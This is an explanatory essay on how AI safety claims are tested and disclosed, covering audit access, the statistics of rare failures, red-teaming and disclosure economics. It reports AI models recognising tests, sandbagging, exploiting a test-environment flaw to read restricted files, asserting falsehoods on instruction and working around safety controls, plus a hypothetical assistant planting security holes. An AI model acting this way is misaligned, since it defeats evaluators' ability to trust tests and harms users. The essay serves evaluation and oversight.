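# Using transparency and third-party testing to show that AI systems meet safety requirements

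## Claims, evidence and the parties involved

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems regularly state that their products are safe enough to release. Regulators, customers, insurers and the public must act on these statements, but they can see only the finished product and what the developer chooses to publish. They can learn more through transparency, in which the developer discloses how it built and tested the system, and third-party testing, in which someone independent of the developer examines the system and reports what they found. Much of this disclosure and testing is still voluntary. On 29 September 2026, executives of six large technology companies signed a White House document promising, among other things, to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

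Makers of other products have long faced the same problem, and there is a standard vocabulary for it. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a list of terms from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines conformity assessment as a "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled".

### The parts of a demonstration

Calder, a hypothetical developer, sells a chat model. Its contract with a large customer requires that fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful requests to the model result in dangerous help. Requirements can also come from laws, technical standards or a developer's own policy. Calder's claim is that its model meets the contract's requirement. Its evidence is a test in which its staff wrote several thousand harmful requests, sent them to the model and counted the replies that gave dangerous help. An outside laboratory checks the test, and the customer, and perhaps its insurer,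 relies on the laboratory's report.

The person who relies on the result is an easily overlooked party to assurance. *The five elements*, from ICAEW, a British professional body for accountants, describes a framework in which an engagement counts as assurance only if the report has at least one intended user besides the party responsible for the information. Even an excellent test demonstrates nothing to anyone outside Calder if the company keeps the results to itself, though it may help Calder fix its model.

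Calder's claim is also less exact than it sounds. Whether it is true depends on what counts as a harmful request, what counts as dangerous help, who decides, and whether the claim covers the bare model or the model with its filters. The mix of requests alone can make the claim true or false. Suppose the model gives dangerous help in response to 1 in 10,000 blunt requests, but to 1 in 50 that a user has disguised as fiction or coursework. If disguised requests make up 1% of the total, the overall rate is about 0.3 in 1,000 and the claim is true. If they make up 10%, the same model's rate is about 2 in 1,000 and the claim is false.

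An argument has to connect the evidence to the claim. Here it might be that the test requests resemble the ones real users send, so the measured rate is close to the rate in use. Safety engineers in aviation and nuclear power write out such arguments in full, in a format called "claims, arguments and evidence". *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) proposed doing the same for AI, and is the early statement of this field's aim. By then, more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders had few ways to tell whether any of them followed those principles. The report proposed that developers make "verifiable claims", which are statements precise enough for evidence and argument to support or disprove. It drew a comparison with air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft maker because of the laws, norms and institutions around it,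 not because of its advertising.

The sample claims in the 2020 report show how hard it is to make claims that can be checked. An expert could investigate whether "the cloud services on which our AI systems run are secure", but nobody could say what would refute a promise to act in line with society's interests. Brundage and colleagues (2020) also concede that some important claims cannot be verified at all.

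ISO/IEC use "verification" only for claims about events that have already happened or results already obtained. For claims about future use, they use the weaker term "validation", which means confirming that the claim is plausible. The laboratory can verify Calder's past test result, but the customer wants to know how the model will behave next month, and the laboratory can only validate a claim about that.

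### What a claim can be about

Safety claims about AI fall into four kinds, and evidence for one kind is often useless for another.

- **Capability**, what a model can do at its best: "The model cannot write a working attack on a software flaw that nobody has published."
- **Tendency**, what it does when several courses are open to it: "When the model fails at a programming task, it reports the failure and does not fake a result."
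- **Safeguards**, whether the protections around a model work: "The filter stops 99% of requests for help with making nerve agents."
- **Company conduct**: "We release no model until the safety team has signed off."

Calder's claim is mainly about safeguards, but it could be true for two reasons. The model may lack dangerous knowledge, or it may have a lot of it and refuse to share it. An evaluator can't determine which is true by testing the model with every filter on. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about public versions of models, whose guardrails can hide the full extent of their capabilities. To measure those capabilities, an evaluator needs a version without refusals or filters. The difference matters if Calder's model is stolen, because a thief would gain little from a model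 that lacks dangerous knowledge, but if the model has that knowledge, safety depends on the refusals holding.

Claims about a developer's conduct need different evidence from claims about its models. To find out whether the safety team signed off, for example, someone has to read decision records and interview staff, because questioning a chat model won't reveal it.

### Who checks, and with what access

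ISO/IEC sort checks by the checker's relation to the product. A first-party check, such as the test by Calder's own staff, comes from the organisation that provides the product. A second-party check comes from someone with an interest in using the product, such as a bank that wants the chat model on its website. A third-party check comes from someone who is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the product.

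Whether a check is first-party depends more on who controls the work than on who employs the checker. If Calder hires a consultant from another firm and directs the work, the check is still first-party. Governments are harder to classify. ISO/IEC counts regulators who protect consumers as second parties because they represent users, while *Conformity Assessment Basics*, from the US standards agency NIST, treats government as a fourth kind of checker with its own role.

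Each kind of party has its limitations. A bank testing an AI system will look hard for answers that could embarrass it in front of clients, but it has much less reason to check whether the system helps with pathogens, since most of that harm would fall on strangers. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), developers' statements draw on inside knowledge but lack credibility, while third parties may be free of conflicts of interest but often lack the access to judge the risk.

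The usual scale for an auditor's access to an AI system has three levels, which Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, adopted from software testing.

With black-box access, the laboratory sends its own requests to Calder's system and reads the replies. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words, which can show how close the model came to complying when it refused. White-box access gives the laboratory the model's full weights (the numbers set by training), its activations (the values it computes while producing a reply) and the means to train it further. Further training is a powerful test because it can reveal dangerous knowledge that the model's refusals had hidden.

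Casper and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access, which is separate from this scale and covers code, training data, documentation and the results of internal tests. Charnock and colleagues treat time as a separate factor too. A laboratory with the full weights and three days to study them may well learn less than one with ordinary access and three months.

People have argued for years about whether black-box access is enough. In 2021, Google argued to the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than reading its source code, such as examining inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. They object that testers can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, that black-box access hides whether a good answer came from the model or from a filter, and that a developer who knows the test can adjust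 the outputs on the test cases without fixing the flaw. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system being audited, and its results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice.

The case for a minimum is convincing, but the guarantee is unconvincing because a reply reflects actual practice only if it comes from the system customers get and that system treats an evaluator's question as it would a customer's.

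### Why the checker starts behind

Calder chooses which system the laboratory tests. Developers usually have several, and Brundage and colleagues (2026) list intermediate versions, research models, previews for partners, variants for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. A single model also behaves differently depending on its instructions, filters and tools. The laboratory's findings may therefore be correct for the version it tested but not apply to the company's other systems.

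Calder also holds the records, so if its staff ran the test five times, only Calder knows. It often knows the questions too, because a black-box test usually sends them to computers that the developer operates. Brundage and colleagues (2026) therefore want secure test environments that keep the company from watching or influencing the test.

Short testing periods give outside evaluators less time to notice problems. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its release. It cut the scope of its work and ended up with four days, NPR reported. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". A short test is not evidence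 of bad faith, since release dates are tight and supervising outside evaluators takes staff.

### Four forms of dishonesty

A developer may never abuse these advantages, but one that wants to pass off a failing system can do so in four ways. Leaving out means withholding a fact that would change the reader's conclusion. Selecting means presenting some results as if they stood for all of them. Substituting means putting forward a different system from the one in use. Falsifying means altering or inventing answers, scores or records. A developer can also do something that looks like any of these without intending to deceive.

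| Form | What a dishonest Calder does | What an honest Calder might do |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out | Tests in English and Swahili, finds dangerous help in 1 of 200 Swahili requests, and reports only the English result | Never thinks of testing in Swahili |
| Selecting | Runs the test eight times and publishes the best run as the result | Discards seven runs because the grading software was broken, and forgets to mention them |
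| Substituting | Sends the laboratory's requests to a more cautious model than customers get | Loosens a filter the week after the test, and nobody thinks to tell the laboratory |
| Falsifying | Rewrites dangerous replies before the laboratory sees them | Copies a figure wrongly into the report |

Substituting and falsifying are forms of manipulation when a developer uses them to change what an evaluator sees so that a failing system passes. A developer can also mislead by leaving information out, without stating anything false. Some omissions are legitimate, though. For example, developers withhold details of how a model might help with chemical or biological weapons because criminals would read them too.

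US rules for publicly funded biomedical research draw the lines differently. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Research misconduct* (2020) defines fabrication as making up data, and falsification as manipulating materials, equipment or processes, or "changing or omitting data or results", so that the record misrepresents the research. Most of the table would fit under falsification. The table's finer division is more useful for AI testing because different checks catch different kinds of deception. If the laboratory repeats Calder's English test, it may expose an invented score, but it will learn nothing about the Swahili test.

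The Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Honest Error* (2025), written for the same research rules, suggests four questions for telling the left-hand cases from the right-hand ones. Is the problem a single slip or part of a pattern? Is the mistake scientifically plausible? Did most of the errors push the data towards the hypothesis? Did the researcher take reasonable steps to correct the data?

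The direction of the errors is probably the most informative of these. If honest mistakes were independent and equally likely to fall either way, ten mistakes would all favour Calder about once in 1,024 cases. But people recheck disappointing results more than pleasing ones, so the mistakes an honest company misses will tend to favour it too. A one-sided pattern therefore justifies a closer look, but isn't enough to conclude that Calder was dishonest.

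Borrowing this guidance poses another problem. The research rules require an institution that opens an inquiry to obtain all the research records it needs, but an evaluator of AI systems usually sees only the records that the developer agrees to show.

A false claim is equally dangerous to the customer whether Calder lied or made a mistake, but the difference matters a lot when designing checks. A company that made a mistake has reason to want it found, while one that is cheating will study the check and look for a way around it. A method that reliably catches mistakes may therefore fail to catch any cheating.

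The AI system can also be the dishonest party, although whether a machine can be called dishonest is debatable. Evaluators told NPR that they worry about models that recognise a test and change their behaviour to pass. A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The effect resembles substitution, because customers get different behaviour from what was tested, although nobody at Calder has swapped anything. Calder would then publish a false claim in good faith, and an inspection of its records and staff would find nothing wrong. How far current models do this is unsettled. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where the models believe that nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, sees fairly strong evidence that today's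 models do not game their tasks for the sake of any very long-term goal.

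## What a passed test shows when everyone is honest

A perfect score supports a much narrower claim than "the model is safe", even if Calder reports every test it runs, the laboratory gets the same model as the customers, and the model answers test questions as it would answer any others.

### From requirement to result

Calder's contract requires that fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful requests result in dangerous help. To test this, the laboratory first defines which requests count as harmful and what a reply must contain to count as dangerous help. It then picks a measure. The obvious choice is the share of requests that get a dangerous reply, but the laboratory could instead measure the share of users who get one when allowed unlimited attempts, which would be much higher. The contract sets the threshold, but the laboratory must decide how many requests to send and how to choose them. It should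 decide both before the run, because a tester who can stop at any time will be tempted to stop while the results look good. The laboratory then sends the requests, grades the replies and uses the results to infer how often the system would give dangerous help in response to requests that weren't tested.

Suppose the laboratory sends n requests and gets no dangerous reply. If the model's true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability that all n requests pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The laboratory solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 to find the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of occurring. When n is above 30, the answer is very close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths or complications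 for new kinds of operation. After 20 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 13.9%, and after 50 trials 5.8%, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers the testing of robots.

For Calder, 3,000 clean requests give an upper bound of 1 in 1,000, which is just enough. The 95% confidence in this bound describes the method, under which a model that fails exactly 1 in 1,000 requests would pass the test about one time in 20. It doesn't mean that this particular model has a 95% chance of meeting the contract, because that also depends on how likely the model was, before the test, to meet it.

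Good models can easily fail the test too. A model that fails 1 in 2,000 requests comfortably meets the contract, but it has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 requests. The laboratory can decide in advance to allow one failure, but it then needs about 4,750 requests to support the same claim.

The calculation also assumes independent trials and an accurate grader. If Calder's staff produced the 3,000 requests by rewording 30 originals, and the model responds the same way to every version of an original, the laboratory has effectively run 30 trials and the bound is about 10%. If the grader misses half of the dangerous replies, the true rate could be twice the calculated bound.

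A published "0%" therefore means little without the underlying counts. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compared zero and near-zero results from several developers and found that the developers had counted different things. OpenAI counted repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, while the tests in the report on Google's Gemini allowed between 5 and 30 attempts, depending on the task. Rounding can also hide failures, since 2 failures in 500 trials is 0.4%, which rounds to 0%.

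### Rare failures

If users send Calder's model 10 million harmful requests a day, a failure rate just under 1 in 1,000 still allows nearly 10,000 dangerous replies a day. Calder can claim a lower rate, but showing that the rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many tests.

| Claimed failure rate | Clean trials needed | Failures still possible per day, at 10 million requests |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 100,000 |
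| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 100 |
| Below 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1 |

Existing test sets are near the top of this table. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts. A model that fails on 1 in 1,000 requests would get through the set without a failure 59% of the time, and a model that fails half as often would do so 77% of the time, so a clean result barely helps to tell them apart. Yet according to Kaur, halving the harm rate is the improvement that safety reports claim most often. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds that the model is the worse of the two if the worse model's failure rate is below about 1 in 70,000. Kaur still sees a use for benchmarks, and points out that about 300 clean prompts are enough for harms as common as 1 in 100.

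Aviation engineers reached this limit decades ago. Some aircraft software has to fail less than once in a billion ten-hour flights. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated that a tester running one copy of such a system would wait over a million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years. They also asked whether engineers could extrapolate from the bugs they had already fixed. In one program, the failure rate had dropped from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% over six bugs. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one would take about 340,000 years to appear.

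Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also considered other kinds of evidence, such as redundant components and good engineering practice, and reached a similar conclusion. Readers took the paper to mean that nobody could ever demonstrate a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reply that they never set such a number, and that the limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for.

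A chat model is in some ways easier to test than flight software. Calder can run many copies at once, and a test reply takes no longer than a real one, so the main limit on running 30 million trials is money. But someone has to grade 30 million replies, and a rate of grading errors that would be harmless in a small test could overwhelm the result. Littlewood and Strigini noticed the same shift in their field. As computers made long tests less expensive, the main doubt became whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the program that judged the answers.

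Testers can also learn about rare failures by getting more information from each request. A model's replies vary, so a request that it refuses today may get a dangerous answer on the five-hundredth attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability p that each request produces the harmful behaviour, even if it has never done so in a test. The paper converts each p into a score, −log(−log p), because extreme value theory suggests that the share of requests above a high score should then fall along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. It fits that line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extends it to estimate the highest p among a much larger number of requests.

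Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tried this on Claude models with requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their tests of the worst request, the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. That accuracy is useful for a developer deciding where to look next, but a factor of ten is a large margin of error for a contract. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which misses the same advice worded differently. They never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, so extrapolating from a few thousand test requests to billions in use remains untested.

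Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number of samples needed to measure how often a model gives harmful answers. They alter the model's internal activations so that it gives such answers far more often, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the unsafe version's. If the unsafe version gives a particular harmful answer 1 time in 10 and the original gives it 1 time in 10,000, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples. The method requires access to the model's activations and its exact probabilities for each word, so an outside laboratory with black-box access couldn't use it.

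### When the requests in use differ from the sample

This arithmetic assumes that the test requests are a fair sample of the ones the model will get. The model from the earlier example fails on 1 in 50 disguised requests but only 1 in 10,000 blunt ones. If 1% of the laboratory's 3,000 requests are disguised, it has about a 40% chance of getting through the test with no failures. It would still break the contract if the bank's users disguised 10% of their requests. Sending more test requests in the same proportions would give a more precise failure rate for the laboratory's mix of requests, not for the bank's.

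A better design tests each type of request separately. With 3,000 disguised requests, the laboratory would expect 60 failures, and it could combine the failure rates for any mix of requests the customer cares about. But it can only do this for types that somebody thought of. Records of past use help, though people's requests change as they find new uses for a model. The problem grows when an AI system can act on its own over many steps. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that moving from testing a model to testing a whole system, and then to testing several interacting systems, adds sources of variation each time.

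The calculation doesn't hold for attackers, because they don't sample at random. The simplest attack is to keep asking. If each attempt at a request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a dangerous reply, a user who makes 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of getting one, by the same arithmetic used to pass the model. Angell and colleagues put 313 plainly harmful questions to five openly available models, with no tricks in the wording. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when they took only its most likely reply, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 tries per question. For the best of the five models, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Innocent rewording could also change a question's failure rate by several orders of magnitude.

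A more skilled attacker learns from each refusal, and once they find a wording that works, they can post it online. Calder's failure rate could then jump overnight without any change to the model.

The laboratory can respond by hiring people to attack the model, a practice known as red-teaming. Each test is then a whole campaign rather than a single request. Kaur gives the example of a team that would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One campaign in which that team did not break the model would be as informative as roughly 4,400 ordinary prompts without a failure. The same result is much weaker evidence if the team breaks nearly every model, safe or unsafe. Kaur makes clear that the 90% and 10% are invented, and an evaluator who wants to use this reasoning needs some way to estimate these rates for a real team.

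### Showing that a model lacks an ability

One verified success, such as a working attack on an unpublished software flaw, is enough to show that a model has an ability, but no comparable observation can show that the ability is absent. A model that gives real help with a weapon in 1 reply in a million will pass a test of 3,000 requests 99.7% of the time, and a model that has no such knowledge will pass it every time.

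Elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do, narrows this gap. An evaluator can give the model worked examples, let it search the web or run code, allow it many attempts, and train it further so that it stops refusing. Failing to elicit an ability is stronger evidence that the model lacks it when the evaluator has tried harder, provided the methods would probably have worked on a model with the ability. The evaluator can check this by trying the same methods on a model known to have it. Jones and colleagues note that a search for failures may miss some because it looks for the wrong kind of attack or stops too early, and may also find failures too rare ever to occur in practice. The evidence that a model lacks an ability would be weaker still if the model underperformed on purpose.

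When a model passes, its developer can honestly claim something closer to "four specialists with full access to our model tried for three weeks to get help making a pathogen and got nothing usable" than "our model can't help make a pathogen". That result would no longer hold if somebody later found a better prompt or connected the model to better tools.

A negative result can leave a lot unresolved, as the largest public experiment on this question in a physical laboratory shows. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little or no laboratory experience were given eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, but only a randomly chosen half could use AI, in the form of the leading models from Anthropic,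 Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

Four of 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), against 5 of 76 without it (6.6%). It would be a mistake to report this as proof that AI gives novices no help, because with nine successes in total, the data fit anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than they expected. They calculate that even if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have detected it only about 36% of the time.

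Other results from the trial point towards some benefit. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When they pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They ran this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison, but it is a reason not to read the main result as showing no effect.

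Hong and colleagues conclude that the benefit is likely modest. That is a fair reading for an average novice using the models of mid-2025, but a poor basis for saying that AI adds no material risk. Many participants struggled to get accurate answers from the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. The researchers say that their figures may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate, and that newer models built for biology make far fewer errors. The trial also gives a reason to doubt more alarming test results. The leading models had outscored experts on written biology tests, yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

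### Joining the tests to an argument

Since no single test can carry a claim about next month's use, developers need a way to combine several kinds of evidence. A safety case does this by breaking the main claim into smaller ones and setting out the support for each. Calder's might look like this:

- The laboratory sent 3,000 harmful requests and found no dangerous reply, as its test records show.
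- Its graders catch nearly all dangerous replies. They found 98 of the 100 that a colleague had planted.
- The requests resemble those that the bank's users send, judging by last month's records.
- Determined attackers won't get much further, because Calder blocks accounts that keep trying and a red team failed to get around the block.
- The bank uses the version that the laboratory tested, according to Calder's release records.

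Writing out the case for a model's safety lets a critic attack a particular line instead of arguing about whether the model feels safe. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) writes out a deliberately naive case. A company thinks there is a 50% chance that its coding assistant is misaligned and would sometimes plant security holes on purpose. It assumes that a misaligned assistant would do so in 1% of tasks, whether or not anyone was testing it. The company runs 1,000 tests and finds nothing. A misaligned assistant would pass all of them with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, so the odds of misalignment fall from even to less than 1 in 20,000.

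That reassurance depends almost entirely on the assumption that a misaligned assistant would plant a hole in 1% of tasks. If it planted one in only 1 task in 10,000, it would pass all 1,000 tests about 90% of the time, so a clean run would lower the company's suspicion only from 50% to about 47%. Over the 10,000 uses the company has planned, such an assistant would plant one hole on average. If the assistant behaved well only when it recognised a test, even a million clean results would prove very little.

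The same problem affects more sophisticated calculations. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) develops statistical limits on the chance that an AI agent completes a dangerous multi-step task, and warns that these limits rest on assumptions that audits don't test. Changing those assumptions can alter the result substantially.

Calder can check some of its own assumptions. It can plant more replies to better estimate how much the graders miss, and the bank can confirm which version it runs. But no test run today can show that next month's requests will resemble last month's, or that no attacker will think of something the red team didn't. Tests also can't settle whether 10,000 dangerous replies a day would be acceptable. Littlewood and Strigini recommend that engineers put a probability on doubts like those about future requests and attackers, and carry it through to the conclusion. If the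 laboratory sees a 10% chance that the bank's users will start sending very different requests, about which it knows nothing, it can justify at most 90% confidence in the claim. Another 30,000 clean replies to requests like last month's would not reduce that 10%.

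## What developers disclose and why silence is hard to read

Calder's safety case rests partly on the company's own records, so how far anyone else can check it depends on what Calder discloses.

### Who gets to see what

Developers disclose different information to the public, regulators and customers. The main public documents are system cards and safety policies. A system card is released with a model and describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. A safety policy sets out which dangers a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them.

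Developers may give regulators fuller reports in confidence than they publish. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish little beyond a summary of their training data, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a yearly scoring of how much developers disclose.

Business customers get technical documentation, such as advice on guarding against attacks, and contract terms that divide liability between them and the developer. All 13 companies in the index publish their terms of use and a log of changes to the model. Six of them don't explain how they number and retire versions. That makes it harder for a customer like the bank to know which version it is using.

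### Reading one system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, is more than 200 pages long. The two products are one model with different filters. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks risky requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Only vetted users get Mythos, for which Anthropic relaxes some of those filters. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, so readers can check some statements more fully than others.

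| Statement in the card | Who could check it | What they couldn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Fable blocks certain risky requests | Anyone with an account | How often it fails across everyone's requests |
| Anthropic's web crawler obeys website owners' instructions | Website owners, from their server logs | Whether Anthropic also collects pages in ways the logs don't identify |
| Tests by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, fit Anthropic's view that the risk from automated AI research is low | METR | Anything METR had no access to |
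| The model falls short of replacing rare experts in developing novel weapons | Specialists with access to an unfiltered version | Whether other specialists would draw the line in the same place |
| Fable and Mythos have identical weights | Only Anthropic | – |
| The model worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the replies Anthropic monitored internally | Only Anthropic | – |

The last figure covers only the cases that the monitoring detected. Anthropic also reports that this monitoring found no deliberate underperformance on tests, which is reassuring only if the monitoring would have detected it.

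Readers can also check a card for inconsistencies. Anthropic writes in the summary that Mythos has "more permissive safeguards" in some fields, but later that it "has no safeguards". Anthropic may mean the released product in one passage and a test version in the other, but readers need to know which it means in each to work out what the tests measured.

The most believable statements are probably the unflattering ones. Anthropic reports that the model is more likely than recent Claude models to follow instructions to assert things it knows are false when it judges the harm to be low. It also reports that an outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it shouldn't have been able to reach. A company has little reason to invent such results, but they don't show that the rest of the card can be trusted, because a company could admit several small faults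 to make readers less likely to suspect that it left out a large one.

### Why silence should be bad news

Economists have a theory of when people will voluntarily reveal unfavourable facts. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) imagined a salesman who knows several facts about his product. The salesman can report or conceal each fact but can't misstate any, because the buyer can see the product demonstrated or the law punishes false advertising.

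Suppose every developer has run the same safety test, scores from 0 to 100 are equally likely, and customers pay according to the score they expect. If nobody published, customers would expect 50 from everyone, so developers with more than 50 would gain by publishing. Customers would then know that the silent ones had scored below 50, and would expect 25 from them. Developers above 25 would then gain by publishing, which would lower the expectation for the rest to 12.5, and so on until only the worst developer had nothing to gain. Economists call this process "unravelling". Sanford Grossman independently reached the same conclusion in the same year.

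Milgrom's result depends on the strong assumptions that communication costs nothing and that the buyer can detect any withholding. If it applied to AI companies, customers could treat a missing test result as a terrible one, and nobody would need disclosure laws. In another version of his model, the salesman reports the facts that most favour his product and withholds the rest, which is closer to what a sceptical reader fears about a 200-page system card.

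### When silence can be innocent

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) asks why managers withhold information that would cost their firms nothing to reveal. One reason is that outsiders may not know whether the managers have any such information. Calder may have published no Swahili results because they were bad or because it never tested in Swahili. If it never tested, it can't easily prove that.

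Suppose there are 1,000 developers and only 500 have tested. Customers know this but can't tell which 500. They expect an average of 50 from developers who haven't tested, and the developers who have tested publish only if their score beats what customers expect from a silent company. Call that expected score t. Of the 500 who have tested, 5t scored below t and stay silent, with an average score of t/2. The average for everyone who is silent must equal t:

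(500 × 50 + 5t × t/2) / (500 + 5t) = t

This simplifies to t² + 200t − 10,000 = 0, which gives t ≈ 41.4. So the roughly 207 developers that scored below 41 hide their scores, and unravelling stops there. Customers can't tell a developer that scored 10 from one that never tested, so they expect a score of about 41 from both.

In this example, about 71% of the silent developers are not hiding a bad score. Customers underrate these developers by about 9 points on average and overrate the rest by about 21. Assuming that every silent developer is hiding a bad score would usually be wrong, but ignoring silence would miss 207 bad results.

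Silence becomes easier to interpret as testing becomes more common. If 90% of developers have tested their systems, tested developers with scores below about 24 stay silent, and about two thirds of all silent developers are withholding a low score. If 99% have tested, the cut-off falls to 9 and about 90% of silent developers are doing so. This calculation assumes that untested systems are as good as tested ones on average. If careless developers test less, silence is a worse sign than these figures suggest.

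Outsiders can therefore learn a lot from knowing that a test took place, even if they never see the result. In Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, firms become willing to disclose lower scores as investors become more likely to know whether a firm has received information. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked AI companies whether they had commissioned independent tests of dangerous capabilities before release. xAI said it had not. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, said it intended to share its model with independent organisations but preferred not to name them. OpenAI named its testers, including METR and the British and American government institutes, so readers can look for each tester's findings and notice if any are missing.

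Requiring developers to publish every test result could discourage testing unless testing is also required. In the example, if no results could be hidden, customers would expect a score of 50 from an untested developer. That is also the average score a developer would get by testing, so paying for a test would gain it nothing on average. When disclosure is voluntary, customers treat an untested developer as a 41, but a developer that tests can expect to be treated as about a 59 because it can withhold a bad score.

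Developers can also have an innocent reason for silence when everyone knows they have evidence but publishing it would harm them. If all 1,000 developers have tested and publishing sets each back the equivalent of 10 points, perhaps by helping a competitor or attracting a lawsuit, those scoring below 20 stay silent. A developer scoring exactly 20 gains nothing by publishing, because it would be left with the equivalent of 10, which is what customers expect from the silent group.

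### When nobody can check what a developer says

All these examples assume that a published score is true. If customers believed any developer that claimed a score of 90, every developer would claim 90, and customers would learn to ignore the number. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that anyone can make freely and nobody can check.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still carry some information if the two sides want nearly the same thing. Suppose a developer wants customers to think its score is 10 points higher than it is, but no more, because customers who expect too much will complain. It can't credibly state its exact score, but it can credibly say whether the score is above or below 30. Customers will take "below 30" to mean about 15 and "above 30" to mean about 65. A developer at exactly 30 wants customers to think it scored 40, which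 is 25 points from both 15 and 65, so it has no reason to prefer either statement. Developers below 30 do better with the lower claim, and those above 30 do better with the higher one. If developers wanted to look 25 or more points better than they are, customers would learn nothing even from this vague message.

A company trying to win a contract probably wants to look as good as possible, so its assurances deserve little weight if they can't be checked. A company that expects to deal with the same customer for years has more reason to be candid, but that doesn't give it a reason to volunteer its worst result.

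### How much developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers disclose. In the latest edition, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. These cover how a company built its model (34), the model itself and its release (30), and how people use it afterwards (36). Seven companies submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers searched public sources for information on the other six. Two researchers scored each indicator separately, agreeing 89% of the time, and then settled their differences. The companies could then respond, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average.

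The average score was 40.7. IBM scored highest with 95, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Of the best-known developers, Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. These scores are for flagship models as of May 2025, so they don't cover system cards published in 2026.

The companies disclosed little about the questions most relevant to safety claims. Twelve of the 13 published tests of what their models could do, but only four both tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. Three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. Only IBM released enough code and prompts for an outsider to repeat a risk test. No company disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data, so readers couldn't tell how much a high score reflected ability rather than memory.

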